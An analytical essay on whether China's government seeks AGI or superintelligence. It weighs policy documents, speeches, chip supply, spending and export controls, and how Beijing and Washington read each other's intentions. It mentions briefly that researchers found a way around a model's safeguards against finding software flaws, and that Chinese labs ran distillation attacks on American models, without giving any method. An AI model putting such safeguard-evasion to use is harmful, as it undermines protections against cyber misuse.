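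These documents are consistent with a government that mainly wants useful AI and takes a modest interest in AGI in case it proves possible. They are weaker evidence about secret programmes, since public documents can leave these out, as President Roosevelt's public budgets did with the Manhattan Project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks Americans largely invented the story of an AI race, acknowledges that he has no knowledge of what China's defence sector is doing.

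### What Xi says at home and abroad

At a Politburo study session he led on AI in October 2018, Xi Jinping called the technology "a key strategic lever" for winning the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to venture into uncharted territory. At the next such session, in April 2025, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes remarks from both sessions as signs of a growing ambition to build AGI.

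The official headline on the 2025 session was tamer. Xi wanted China to be self-reliant and "Strongly Oriented Toward Applications", according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's Helen Toner pointed out in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that the official summary left out generative AI, language models and agents as well as AGI and superintelligence. Another contributor to the same forum read it as "game on for AI supremacy".

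A leader with any of the three motives could talk about winning the advantage in AI, and Xi might say much the same about electric cars. His 2018 remarks came four years before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone in any government was planning for superintelligence, so the remarks are weak evidence of a decision to build it.

In July 2026, Xi told a foreign audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was "a new engine of world economic growth" and that he wanted it "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). His four recommendations covered openness, safety, respect for different cultures and international governance, and none concerned AGI. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. He also said China's core "smart economy" industries were already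 worth at least 1 trillion yuan. If he was measuring the same thing as the 2017 plan, China has roughly reached its target for 2030.

Governments usually speak more gently to foreigners than to their own officials, so the Shanghai speech is weaker evidence than the Politburo sessions. But Xi stressed applications to both audiences, and he had less reason to mislead the officials who have to carry out his policy. His insistence on human control fits Dugan's view that the party wouldn't want a machine it couldn't control. But it doesn't rule out an interest in superintelligence, since the heads of American AI companies also insist on human control while trying to build it.

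Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes experts who think the Chinese government's cautious public statements give Americans too little information, so Americans speculate instead.

### Two readings of the same record

Jamestown holds that AGI is a top priority for the Chinese state and has been moving up its agenda for years. Its best evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers try to build agents with the core mental abilities of people. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including shared computing power and research on brain-inspired systems. Anhui province helped run a national AGI competition with more than 300 teams, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed several branches of AGI research it wanted to support.

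Jamestown also argues that the Party wants both AGI and applications, because useful products bring in money and political support and advanced research makes China independent.

Researchers at CSET reached a similar view by examining scientific papers that Chinese researchers published between 2018 and 2022. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

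This evidence refutes the claim that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI. Jamestown's case that AGI is central is weaker. It treats Xi's 2018 speech as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, though he didn't use the term, and his 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement. It also counts AI Plus as AGI policy because the plan promotes agents and large general models. That standard is too broad, since it would also count routine uses of AI, such as a ministry using a chatbot to answer the telephone.

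Researchers with quite different politics think China puts AI applications first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing mainly to make AI cheaper and more widely used, and to put it into cars, phones and robots. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a two-country race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". The American Enterprise Institute has warned against an American moratorium, but its *China's AI Strategy* also finds Chinese policymakers far more concerned with near-term adoption. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic in its debate had the stronger case, especially about government policy, because it found no clear evidence that senior leaders expected AGI soon.

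The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both could accept that China funds some AGI research and puts much more effort into applications. Jamestown expects a successful AGI programme to close the gap with American companies and bring the technology under Party control. A government acting out of fear might want the same things, so even Jamestown's reading doesn't establish that Beijing is greedy in Glaser's sense.

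Chinese policy has also been too erratic to be a steady pursuit of AGI. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese leaders thought the country had largely caught up with the United States, and they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares. After ChatGPT's release, they realized they were behind, just as the economy was slumping. Regulators softened their rules for generative AI, and a Chinese legal scholar used the phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" as the title of an article.

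The change after ChatGPT looks like a response to American progress by a government that feared falling behind in an important technology during an economic slowdown. Leaders could have this fear without believing in superintelligence.

Some people in China's policy circles are skeptical of AI. Fu (2025) writes in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* that a growing number of Chinese academics, scientists and commentators think AI's economic promise is exaggerated, or worry about lost jobs and uncoordinated spending.

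### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies want AGI, and their founders say so. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie of Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, has spoken of research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". In September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Others have been more cautious, including Robin Li of Baidu, who said that nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

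Wu has said that Alibaba wants AGI because it would create the world's largest industry. He expects it to do more than 80 per cent of what people can do, and wages make up about half of the world's output. A company can want very powerful AI for this reason without wanting to dominate America, but it might still build a system that its government could use to do so, or that nobody could control.

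The companies also expect to reach AGI differently. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly from machines that learn in the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. She thinks each side's vision reflects what it already has, which is factories in China and chips in America. Chinese companies do work on self-improving AI, but they think runaway improvement is a long way off because they are short of computing power, according to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026). Policymakers seem to agree.

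Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe, and that this view makes him an outlier. He notes that some of them have discussed self-improving AI on earnings calls. But he says they see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of safety and security to American laboratories and then build on the solutions.

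A founder's ambitions are evidence of the state's aims only if the state supports them. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, but hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang and Li supposedly discussed the government's annual work report. The finished report promised the AI Plus initiative, wider use of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI.

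The authorities have since become more protective of DeepSeek. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials screen the company's investors and have told recruiters not to approach its staff, and that some employees have handed in their passports because they may know state secrets. A government might take these steps to guard a superintelligence project, or to guard any company that had just embarrassed its foreign rivals.

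Chinese regulators also make companies register and test new models before releasing them to the public. In 2023 Baidu waited months for permission to offer its chatbot to everyone. These controls are better evidence about products than about research, since a company can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to release the last one. ChinaTalk's sceptic, however, takes them as proof that China isn't racing.

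### Money and computing power

American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. Alibaba's February 2025 plan was to spend $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. In 2024, Google spent $52.6 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Amazon $77.8 billion. Brookings cites a projection that total American spending on computing for AI will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

Chinese investors have not made up the difference. Sheehan reports that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and was on course for a similar total in 2025. Private AI investment outside China had reached roughly $100 billion by early September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) partly blames the Chinese government, saying its willingness to crush new technology for ideological purity had frightened investors. A government rushing to reach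 superintelligence would have taken more care to keep potential investors.

The largest Chinese sums for AI come from the state, which spreads them widely. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, or $28 billion a year. The money covers chips, data and algorithms, but also robots, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund was worth $47 billion. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, cites a Bloomberg report of plans for up to 500 billion yuan more in chip subsidies. China would want its own chips whether it meant to build a superintelligence, match an American one or run its hospitals.

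The gap in spending also showed in what companies built. ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that in early 2025 nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips like those in America.

China has no central state project to build AGI. People who doubt that China is racing often cite this, but on its own it is weak evidence, because the United States has no such project either. Chinese companies, however, mostly can't pay for a race themselves as American companies can, so a Chinese government that badly wanted superintelligence would probably have to organise and fund the work. It did this under Mao, when it concentrated its scientists and money on the "two bombs, one satellite" campaign, which gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. ChinaTalk notes that Xi likes to invoke that campaign, but it found no sign that he had started one for AGI.

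### Restrained, or merely short of chips

It is hard to infer what China's leaders want from any of the evidence about computing power. American export controls have kept China from buying the best chips, and its own chipmakers produce too few. A country in that position will have small data centres, efficient models and a policy of using AI in factories whether or not its leaders are seeking superintelligence. Brookings says that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency partly out of necessity.

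Suppose an official thinks the three motives are equally likely, and then learns that China has no training site as large as America's largest. If China can't get the chips, she might expect this 90 per cent of the time if its government sought superintelligence for advantage or feared lacking it, and always if it mainly wanted useful AI. Her probability that the government mainly wants useful AI should rise only from 33 to 36 per cent.

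If China could buy all the chips it wanted, finding no giant site would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's aims. She might then expect to find none 20 per cent of the time if Beijing sought an advantage, 50 per cent if it was frightened, and 95 per cent if it mainly wanted useful AI. Finding none would raise her estimate of the chance that it mainly wanted useful AI to 58 per cent, and lower her estimate of the chance that it sought an advantage to 12 per cent.

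One way round the difficulty is to look at how China uses the chips it has. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for ten sites of 100,000. But their owners had spread them across smaller sites, many of which were underused. A government determined to reach AGI would have even more reason to pool its chips if they were scarce. However, the chips could also have been scattered because local officials each wanted a data centre to show their superiors, which would reflect weak control rather than a choice by the leadership.

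Beijing has also turned down chips it could have had, which a government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would surely not have done. When Washington let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip makers, according to Brookings. Arcesati describes a compromise in which companies may use some foreign chips for more advanced work while Huawei and others catch up.

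This is probably the best public evidence that China is not sprinting. It is weaker evidence against a slower effort, because a patient government might accept a delay now, out of either greed or fear, so that Washington could never cut off its supply. The head of the Chinese company MiniMax has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communists' year-long retreat across China in the 1930s.

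Most of China's leading models are free for anyone to download, which is another clue to what its government wants. The new Five-Year Plan supports this practice, and Xi encouraged it in Shanghai. A government that expected to dominate the world with its best model would not let a company give that model to the Americans. But while China is behind, releasing its models gives American laboratories little they don't already have, and it wins customers abroad. The policy would be stronger evidence if China kept it after taking the lead.

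On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing mainly wants useful AI and its own chips, and is paying for some research on AGI in case it matters. Dugan is right that there is little evidence that Beijing wants superintelligence. But there is also little public evidence for the other half of his claim, that Chinese leaders fear they need superintelligence to compete. Their plans and spending instead show a fear of depending on foreign chips.

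### Copying American models

American companies accuse Chinese ones of large-scale distillation. Anthropic has reported attacks by three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reports. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, also reports accusations against Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. The accusers compete with these companies, and Anthropic has used distillation to argue for tighter controls on China. But three rival American companies have made the same complaint, and Brookings accepts that distillation may partly explain how Chinese models do so well with fewer chips. It doesn't think distillation is the whole explanation, because distillation has limits and Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

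Even if every accusation is true, distillation is weak evidence that Beijing wants to dominate. Training a model on a rival's answers can cheaply bring it close to the rival's level, but it is a poor way to get far beyond that. A business that wanted a good product at low cost would do it, and so would a country afraid of falling too far behind. A government seeking a decisive lead might start the same way, but it would eventually have to do more of its own research, which takes computing power that China lacks.

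The companies may also have acted without instructions. The commission finds that China's leaders have put less pressure on companies over how they train their models than over whether they use Chinese chips. So Beijing tolerates the copying, or at least hasn't made stopping it a priority. Many governments of poorer countries, including that of the United States in the nineteenth century, have tolerated their companies copying foreign technology.

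### Autumn 2026 and the evidence to watch

The belief that China isn't interested in AGI has weakened since the summer. Thompson, who consulted a dozen specialists in September, cites a leaked transcript of a May meeting with investors showing that Liang was still devoted to building AGI. He also notes that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help. Sheehan told him that AI was now "far and away" the technology China's leaders cared about most, though they still saw it as something to add to other industries.

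Official policy has changed much less. ChinaTechNews' *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (2026) reports that in late September the science minister, Yin Hejun, announced a programme that put AI beside quantum technology, chips, fusion and deep-sea exploration. It includes platforms for "AI scientists". Automated research might one day produce an intelligence explosion, but under the Five-Year Plan, AI in science is meant for work on such things as new materials, energy and medicine. On 3 November state planners promised to deepen AI Plus, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). A few days earlier, a programme carried in People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) had explained the campaign to the public. Its host was Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing institute that Jamestown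 considers a flagship of the state's pursuit of AGI.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found in November that some influential people in China's AI policy community had become more worried about the risks of the most advanced models. Some were interested in slowing development, though the wider community was sceptical. Their worry is reassuring in one way, but it is also a sign that they believe AI could transform the world. ChinaTalk's believer observed that people who don't expect this have no reason to fear that AI will end the world. Chinese officials who come to take superintelligence seriously might decide to avoid it, to make sure America doesn't have it alone, or to get it first.

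ChinaTalk would change its mind if the government or large investors began concentrating resources radically and changed how they talk in public. Some narrower signs would help distinguish the motives. One is whether Beijing, if it builds the very large clusters it is studying, gives them to one or two laboratories for training or rents them to thousands of businesses. Targets for what models can do would be more significant than targets for how many companies use them. It would be a bad sign if officials ordered a leading laboratory to stop publishing its models and there was no commercial reason to stop.

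China's intentions will be easiest to judge once it has enough chips, either because Huawei makes them or because the United States sells them. China's leaders would then have to choose how to use them, and outsiders could see how much of their earlier restraint was due only to the shortage. But by then China would also be much better able to build a superintelligence if it wanted one.

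## How China reads the United States, and whether fear of a race creates one

Chinese officials also have to guess a rival's intentions from outside, though they have more to read than Americans do. President Trump posts his aims online, American agencies publish their rules, and the heads of AI companies write essays about what they hope to build. Even a careful reader of these sources could misjudge American intentions. If Chinese leaders decide that the United States means to dominate China with AI, they might start racing, which many Americans think China is already doing.

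### The security minister's six dangers

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence and secret police agency, set out his fears in the magazine of the country's internet regulator. In David Cowhig's translation (2026), Chen writes that countries now compete over AI more than over any other technology, and calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He repeats Xi Jinping's instruction to keep the initiative. He wants China to mobilise resources nationwide for a leap in its AI capabilities and to concentrate on applications, as Beijing's other plans do.

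Chen then lists six dangers, which the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reprinted in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The first is to Party rule. More than 500 million people in China now use AI products, and Chen warns that "hostile forces" can cheaply produce fake videos, rumours and automated comments to turn people against the government. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The New York Times, in a report Infobae carried in Spanish, that he thinks officials worry about something like a fake video of Xi making an announcement, which could cause chaos before anyone corrected it.

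The second danger is cyberattack. Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI can now find software flaws and turn them into weapons quickly and cheaply. He does not claim that anyone has used either model against China, and he leaves out China's own hacking, as Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

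Third, Chen worries about foreign spies who use AI to collect data and Chinese users who give secrets to foreign AI products. According to Infobae, Anthropic had reported the previous week that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, was passing its users' questions to Claude. Some of those questions included surveillance video linked to the Chinese military.

Chen also warns of foreign monopoly, opaque algorithms that disrupt social order, and a change in how wars are fought. He cites the use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran, and argues that whichever side has algorithms that perceive, judge and strike more precisely will take the initiative on the battlefield.

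Most of this expresses fear, but very little of it concerns superintelligence. According to The Standard's *China's spy chief warns of national security risks from AI*, Chen did not mention existential risk or slowing AI development. Fake videos and hacking tools already exist, and any government would want protection from them. The article is therefore good evidence that Beijing fears American AI, but it doesn't support Patrick Dugan's more specific claim that Chinese leaders fear they need superintelligence to compete.

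Ambition is less evident in the article than an American reader might expect. The passage on war is consistent with either planning an attack or expecting one. The passages on seizing the initiative and making a leap are more ambitious, and China would presumably want those things even if the United States had no AI. But Chen ties them to industry and public welfare as well as to rivalry, so they don't show that he wants dominance.

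Chen also stands to gain from alarm, as the American Air Force did during the missile gap. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he asks for stronger security reviews and a new platform for monitoring AI risks. His ministry was warning about AI long before American models could do much harm. In 2023 it argued that systems such as ChatGPT might fundamentally change national security, as Vanessa Cai reported in the South China Morning Post. In September 2025 Chen wrote in the same magazine that foreign suppression of China's cyber industry was the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity, according to Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025). Naming particular American models was new, and Chan thinks the latest warning was much broader than earlier ones about single products.

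### What Beijing has seen

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington has since tightened the rules several times and loosened them a few times. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Trump has added the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who wanted proof of hostile American aims could cite these public actions and statements.

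The Commerce Department then restricted the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. The department lifted it on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

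China does not seem to have been the cause of the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. But even the British broadcaster LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* presented the order as a major escalation of American efforts against foreign adversaries' AI. Chinese officials could easily have drawn the same conclusion. They could also see that Washington could cut off a model's users around the world at once, which it can't do to a model that people have already downloaded. That gives other countries a reason to prefer Chinese models.

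Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips they could not import by renting them in foreign data centres. In November Washington restricted this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two governments couldn't settle the matter, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

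### Chinese views of American aims

Chinese officials usually explain these measures as an attempt to monopolise AI and hold China back. Dario Amodei gave them another example on 12 September, when he published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI and continued limits on China's access to chips. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

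On the day Guo spoke, Trump described efforts to make his administration slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports both reactions. A Chinese state newspaper objected to the half of Amodei's proposal that it saw as an attempt to contain China, while Trump objected to the other half, a slowdown, because he thought the people who wanted one were helping China.

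Official replies are meant for the public, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told The New York Times that Beijing sees AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" rather than as a shared humanitarian mission. If he is right, Chinese officials will look for a commercial or military purpose behind any American safety proposal, and they would easily find one in Amodei's.

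Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks Americans pursue AI as if seeking divine enlightenment. In an essay that the newsletter Sinification translated, he argues that they want to reach "the singularity", when machines surpass people, and fear that China will reach it first. He expects the American AI boom to end like the dot-com bubble. Meanwhile, he wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI.

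Di's ambitions for China concern its markets and influence. His view also poses a problem for the theory that American racing frightens China into racing, because someone who thinks the Americans are pursuing a delusion has no reason to join them unless they start to succeed.

Qi Haotian of Peking University takes the danger more seriously. His *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) describes two militaries that each fear falling behind and therefore speed up, so that they might "win the race but lose security". This resembles a spiral, and Qi thinks it is worse than a simple security dilemma because each side also wants to use AI to change things to its own advantage. In Charles Glaser's terms, both would be partly greedy. Qi's view is notable from a Chinese scholar because his government insists that it doesn't want an AI arms race.

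Qi is also worried about nuclear weapons. If AI helped the stronger side find the weaker side's missiles, the weaker side might think it had to launch them before they were destroyed. This would take only better sensors and software, so a Chinese government that dismissed superintelligence could still have good reason to fear an American lead.

### How Beijing might misread Washington

Americans often treat Chinese AI companies as parts of a single state project, and Chinese observers may make the same mistake about American ones. Chen's list of the ways unnamed countries hold others back includes both export controls and blacklists, which governments impose, and "closed-source ecosystems", which are mostly the work of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed that don't depend on China.

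Claude Mythos is an especially poor example of a weapon controlled by a united America. LBC reported that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Amodei's September essay didn't represent American policy either, since Trump disagreed with him about slowing down.

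Chinese officials do notice divisions within the United States. In March a Defence Ministry spokesman commented on reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Such a demand suggests that the Pentagon doesn't already control these companies. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks officials in Beijing know that disputes within the Trump administration are driving the latest chip curbs. She thinks this is one reason Xi stays close to Trump.

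Anthropic defied the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude, but in June it obeyed a Commerce Department order it disagreed with. A cautious planner in Beijing could accept that American companies sometimes act independently of the government and still assume that Washington would take control of a superintelligence if one of them built it.

The Trump administration's vocabulary makes misperception worse. When the administration promises "dominance", it often means that the world should run on American technology, and it has approved large chip sales to China for that purpose. Chinese officials have spent decades denouncing American "hegemonism", a word Chen also uses, and are likely to hear something more threatening. The administration's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" is even riskier. A Chinese analyst who saw the phrase in an American budget might think the money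 was for a superintelligence project when it was for software used by tax inspectors.

Coincidences can also mislead. The rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, while Xi was receiving Trump in Shenzhen. In 1965 American officials interpreted the raid at Pleiku as a message because of who was visiting Hanoi and Saigon. Chinese officials could have read the rule's date in the same way, as an insult or as a sign that Trump's friendliness was a cover. The disputes that Garcia Herrero describes are a more likely explanation for the timing. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, does not expect any summit to change America's decision to compete with China, and warns against "excessive illusions".

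### Testing the self-fulfilling claim

In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), Grace Werner, a writer in San Francisco, argues that fear of a race creates one. In Werner's account, Chinese leaders also hear American companies' warnings that whoever leads in AI will rule permanently. If they believe these warnings, they could sensibly try to catch up, or try to stop everyone else, perhaps by disrupting chip production or moving against Taiwan. Either response would seem to confirm what the Americans feared. Werner still agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage.

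To test whether fear of a race creates one, we can compare American moves with the Chinese steps that followed, though a step that follows a move is not necessarily a response to it. Suppose China announced notable AI measures at random times, averaging one every two months, regardless of what the United States did. At least one would still fall in the two months after any given American move about 63 per cent of the time (1 − e⁻¹). So it matters whether China had already planned the step before the American move.

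| American move | Chinese step that followed | Was it already planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium, July 2023 | Probably not |
| Tighter chip controls, October 2023 | Third state chip fund, May 2024 | Yes in kind, since the first fund dates from 2014, but it was larger |
| More chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America, 3 December 2024 | Only as a reply kept ready |
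| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI Plus plan, August 2025 | Yes, the premier had announced AI Plus in March 2024 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, March 2026 | The plan was due anyway, but the mention was new |
| Claude Mythos, first half of 2026 | Companies and universities build AI cyber forces, June 2026 | Partly, but Mythos seems to have hastened it |
| Suspension of foreigners' access, June 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes, almost certainly |
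| Rule on overseas data centres, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, the same month | No |

China's clearest replies to American export controls are its own limits on exports of minerals that American chip makers need. It imposed the December 2024 ban one day after new American controls. These measures hurt the United States but didn't bring China any closer to superintelligence. They are ordinary trade-war measures, which two countries could also use in a dispute over steel.

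Most of the steps that did build up Chinese AI began before the American policies that might seem to explain them. AI Plus was more than a year old when the White House published its Action Plan. Moonshot released Kimi K3 five weeks after the American order on Anthropic's models, to coincide with a conference in Shanghai, according to Fortune (2026). A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to prepare, so the company can't have begun it in response to the order.

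The two remaining cases fit Werner's theory better. The mention of AGI in the Five-Year Plan came eight months after the Action Plan, and American talk of dominance may have contributed to it. But the Politburo had been using the term since 2023, and the planners gave it only a few words, so if this was the only effect of the American talk, it was a small one.

The cyber case is stronger. In June 2026 Chinese security companies and leading universities were building autonomous AI agents and training specialists to counter AI-driven attacks, with Mythos as a main concern, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). They were developing offensive capabilities as well as defensive ones, so an American official could reasonably see a new threat. This is how a spiral works, but this one started with a product that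 could find software flaws, and the Chinese would have had to respond to Mythos even if nobody in America had spoken of a race.

Chinese regulators also softened their rules in 2023, after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. Chinese policy seems to respond more to what American companies release and what Washington forbids than to what American politicians say. If so, the next American model could alarm Beijing even if Americans dropped every slogan about winning. The slogans may do more harm later, if Chinese leaders come to believe that superintelligence is possible and look back at what Americans said they would do with it.

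### Did the chip controls hasten self-reliance?

The American export controls of October 2022 can't have given Beijing the idea of self-reliance, because China had wanted its own chips long before then. The state set up its first large semiconductor fund in 2014. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, a plan to strengthen ten industries, including chips and electric vehicles. China became the world's largest producer of electric vehicles, and American export controls had little to do with that progress.

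The controls of 2022 and 2023 might still have made China spend more. Its first chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan, the second, in 2019, about 204 billion, and the third 344 billion. If the third had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have raised 300 billion yuan. By this rough estimate, the controls account for at most 44 billion yuan, or 13 per cent of the third fund.

That could be too low, because the second fund may have been a reaction too. In 2018 Washington nearly put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of business by forbidding Americans to supply it, and in 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei. Anyone who dates American pressure from 2022 will mistake some of its effects for plans China already had. But the first fund, in 2014, and the industrial plan, in 2015, came before both cases.

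The controls probably had more effect on companies than on the government. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's chips and had little reason to use worse Chinese ones to please the industry ministry. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia, they shared the state's interest in Chinese chips, and Huawei gained customers that subsidies had not won it. Alvin Graylin is probably right that this sped up China's chip programme.

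American export controls gave China more reason to make its own chips but denied it the best machines for making them, and its AI companies remain short of computing power. The controls therefore didn't necessarily speed up Chinese AI. American officials who wanted to slow Chinese AI for a few years could accept that the controls had strengthened China's wish for independence and still think them worthwhile. But they would have to worry more about what happens when Chinese chip makers catch up.

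The effect may also be hard to undo. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed their sale. It may have been following its old plan, or have learned since 2022 that Washington can cut off supplies whenever it likes. In 2024, Chen's *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* already linked security to technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions, according to a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The November rule will have strengthened the argument for buying Chinese.

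### Safety rules in a country that feels behind

A government's decision not to regulate can also start a race. After the White House published its Action Plan, Chinese advocates of AI safety rules reportedly found it harder to make their case at home. This is plausible because Chinese leaders have loosened their controls before when they felt technologically weak. An official who wanted to slow a Chinese laboratory would have had to justify doing so just after the Americans had promised to remove obstacles for their own laboratories.

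The report would be stronger evidence if it included an example of a rule that Beijing dropped or weakened for this reason. Chinese advocates may also have hoped that foreigners would relay the complaint to Washington. They have not lost every argument since. The day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which names "loss of control" as a core risk, though Martin notes that it is guidance, not law.

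Chen wants laws on AI research as well as on its use. He might be a powerful ally for people who worry about uncontrollable AI, but his reasons differ from theirs. Rules against fake videos of Xi wouldn't stop a company from training a model it couldn't control. If someone in Beijing proposed a rule that would prevent this but delay Chinese companies by six months, opponents could argue that America would use the time to pull further ahead. American companies have made the same argument about China for years.

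## Whether a state can show its intentions and have them checked

If Washington and Beijing are racing because each misjudges the other, better information should slow them down. Either government could announce that it does not want to dominate anyone with superintelligence, but a government that did want to would probably say the same, so the other side would learn nothing.

Suppose an American official puts the chance that China is greedy at 40 per cent, and China then promises to use AI only for peaceful purposes. If a greedy state is as likely to make that promise as a state that wants only security, her estimate should stay at 40 per cent. Now suppose China does something that 80 per cent of security seekers but only 20 per cent of greedy states would do. In 100 such cases, China would be a security seeker in 60 and would take the action in 48 of them. It would be greedy in the other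 40 and would take the action in eight. Her estimate should therefore fall to 8 in 56, or about 14 per cent, which is well below the one-in-three limit at which mutual restraint becomes possible.

Scholars call such an act a costly signal, because a state with other intentions would lose too much by imitating it. How sharply the act must separate greedy states from security seekers depends on the official's initial estimate that the rival is greedy. If she starts at 40 per cent, her estimate falls below one in three as long as greedy states are less than three-quarters as likely to act as security seekers. If she starts at 90 per cent, they have to be less than one-eighteenth as likely. A modest gesture can therefore be enough between wary states, but hardly any gesture will reassure states that are nearly certain of each other's hostility.

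If China does not act, the official's estimate should also change, rising to 73 per cent (32 in 44), though leaders in Beijing may not know that anyone was waiting for them to act.

### Why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one

In the 1990s James Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to make a threat believable. It can tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that would humiliate its leader if he broke it. Or it can sink costs by spending money up front on, say, fortifications. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that an honest state loses nothing by tying its hands, because it means to keep its word anyway. A state that is ready to fight can therefore prove it while giving up little.

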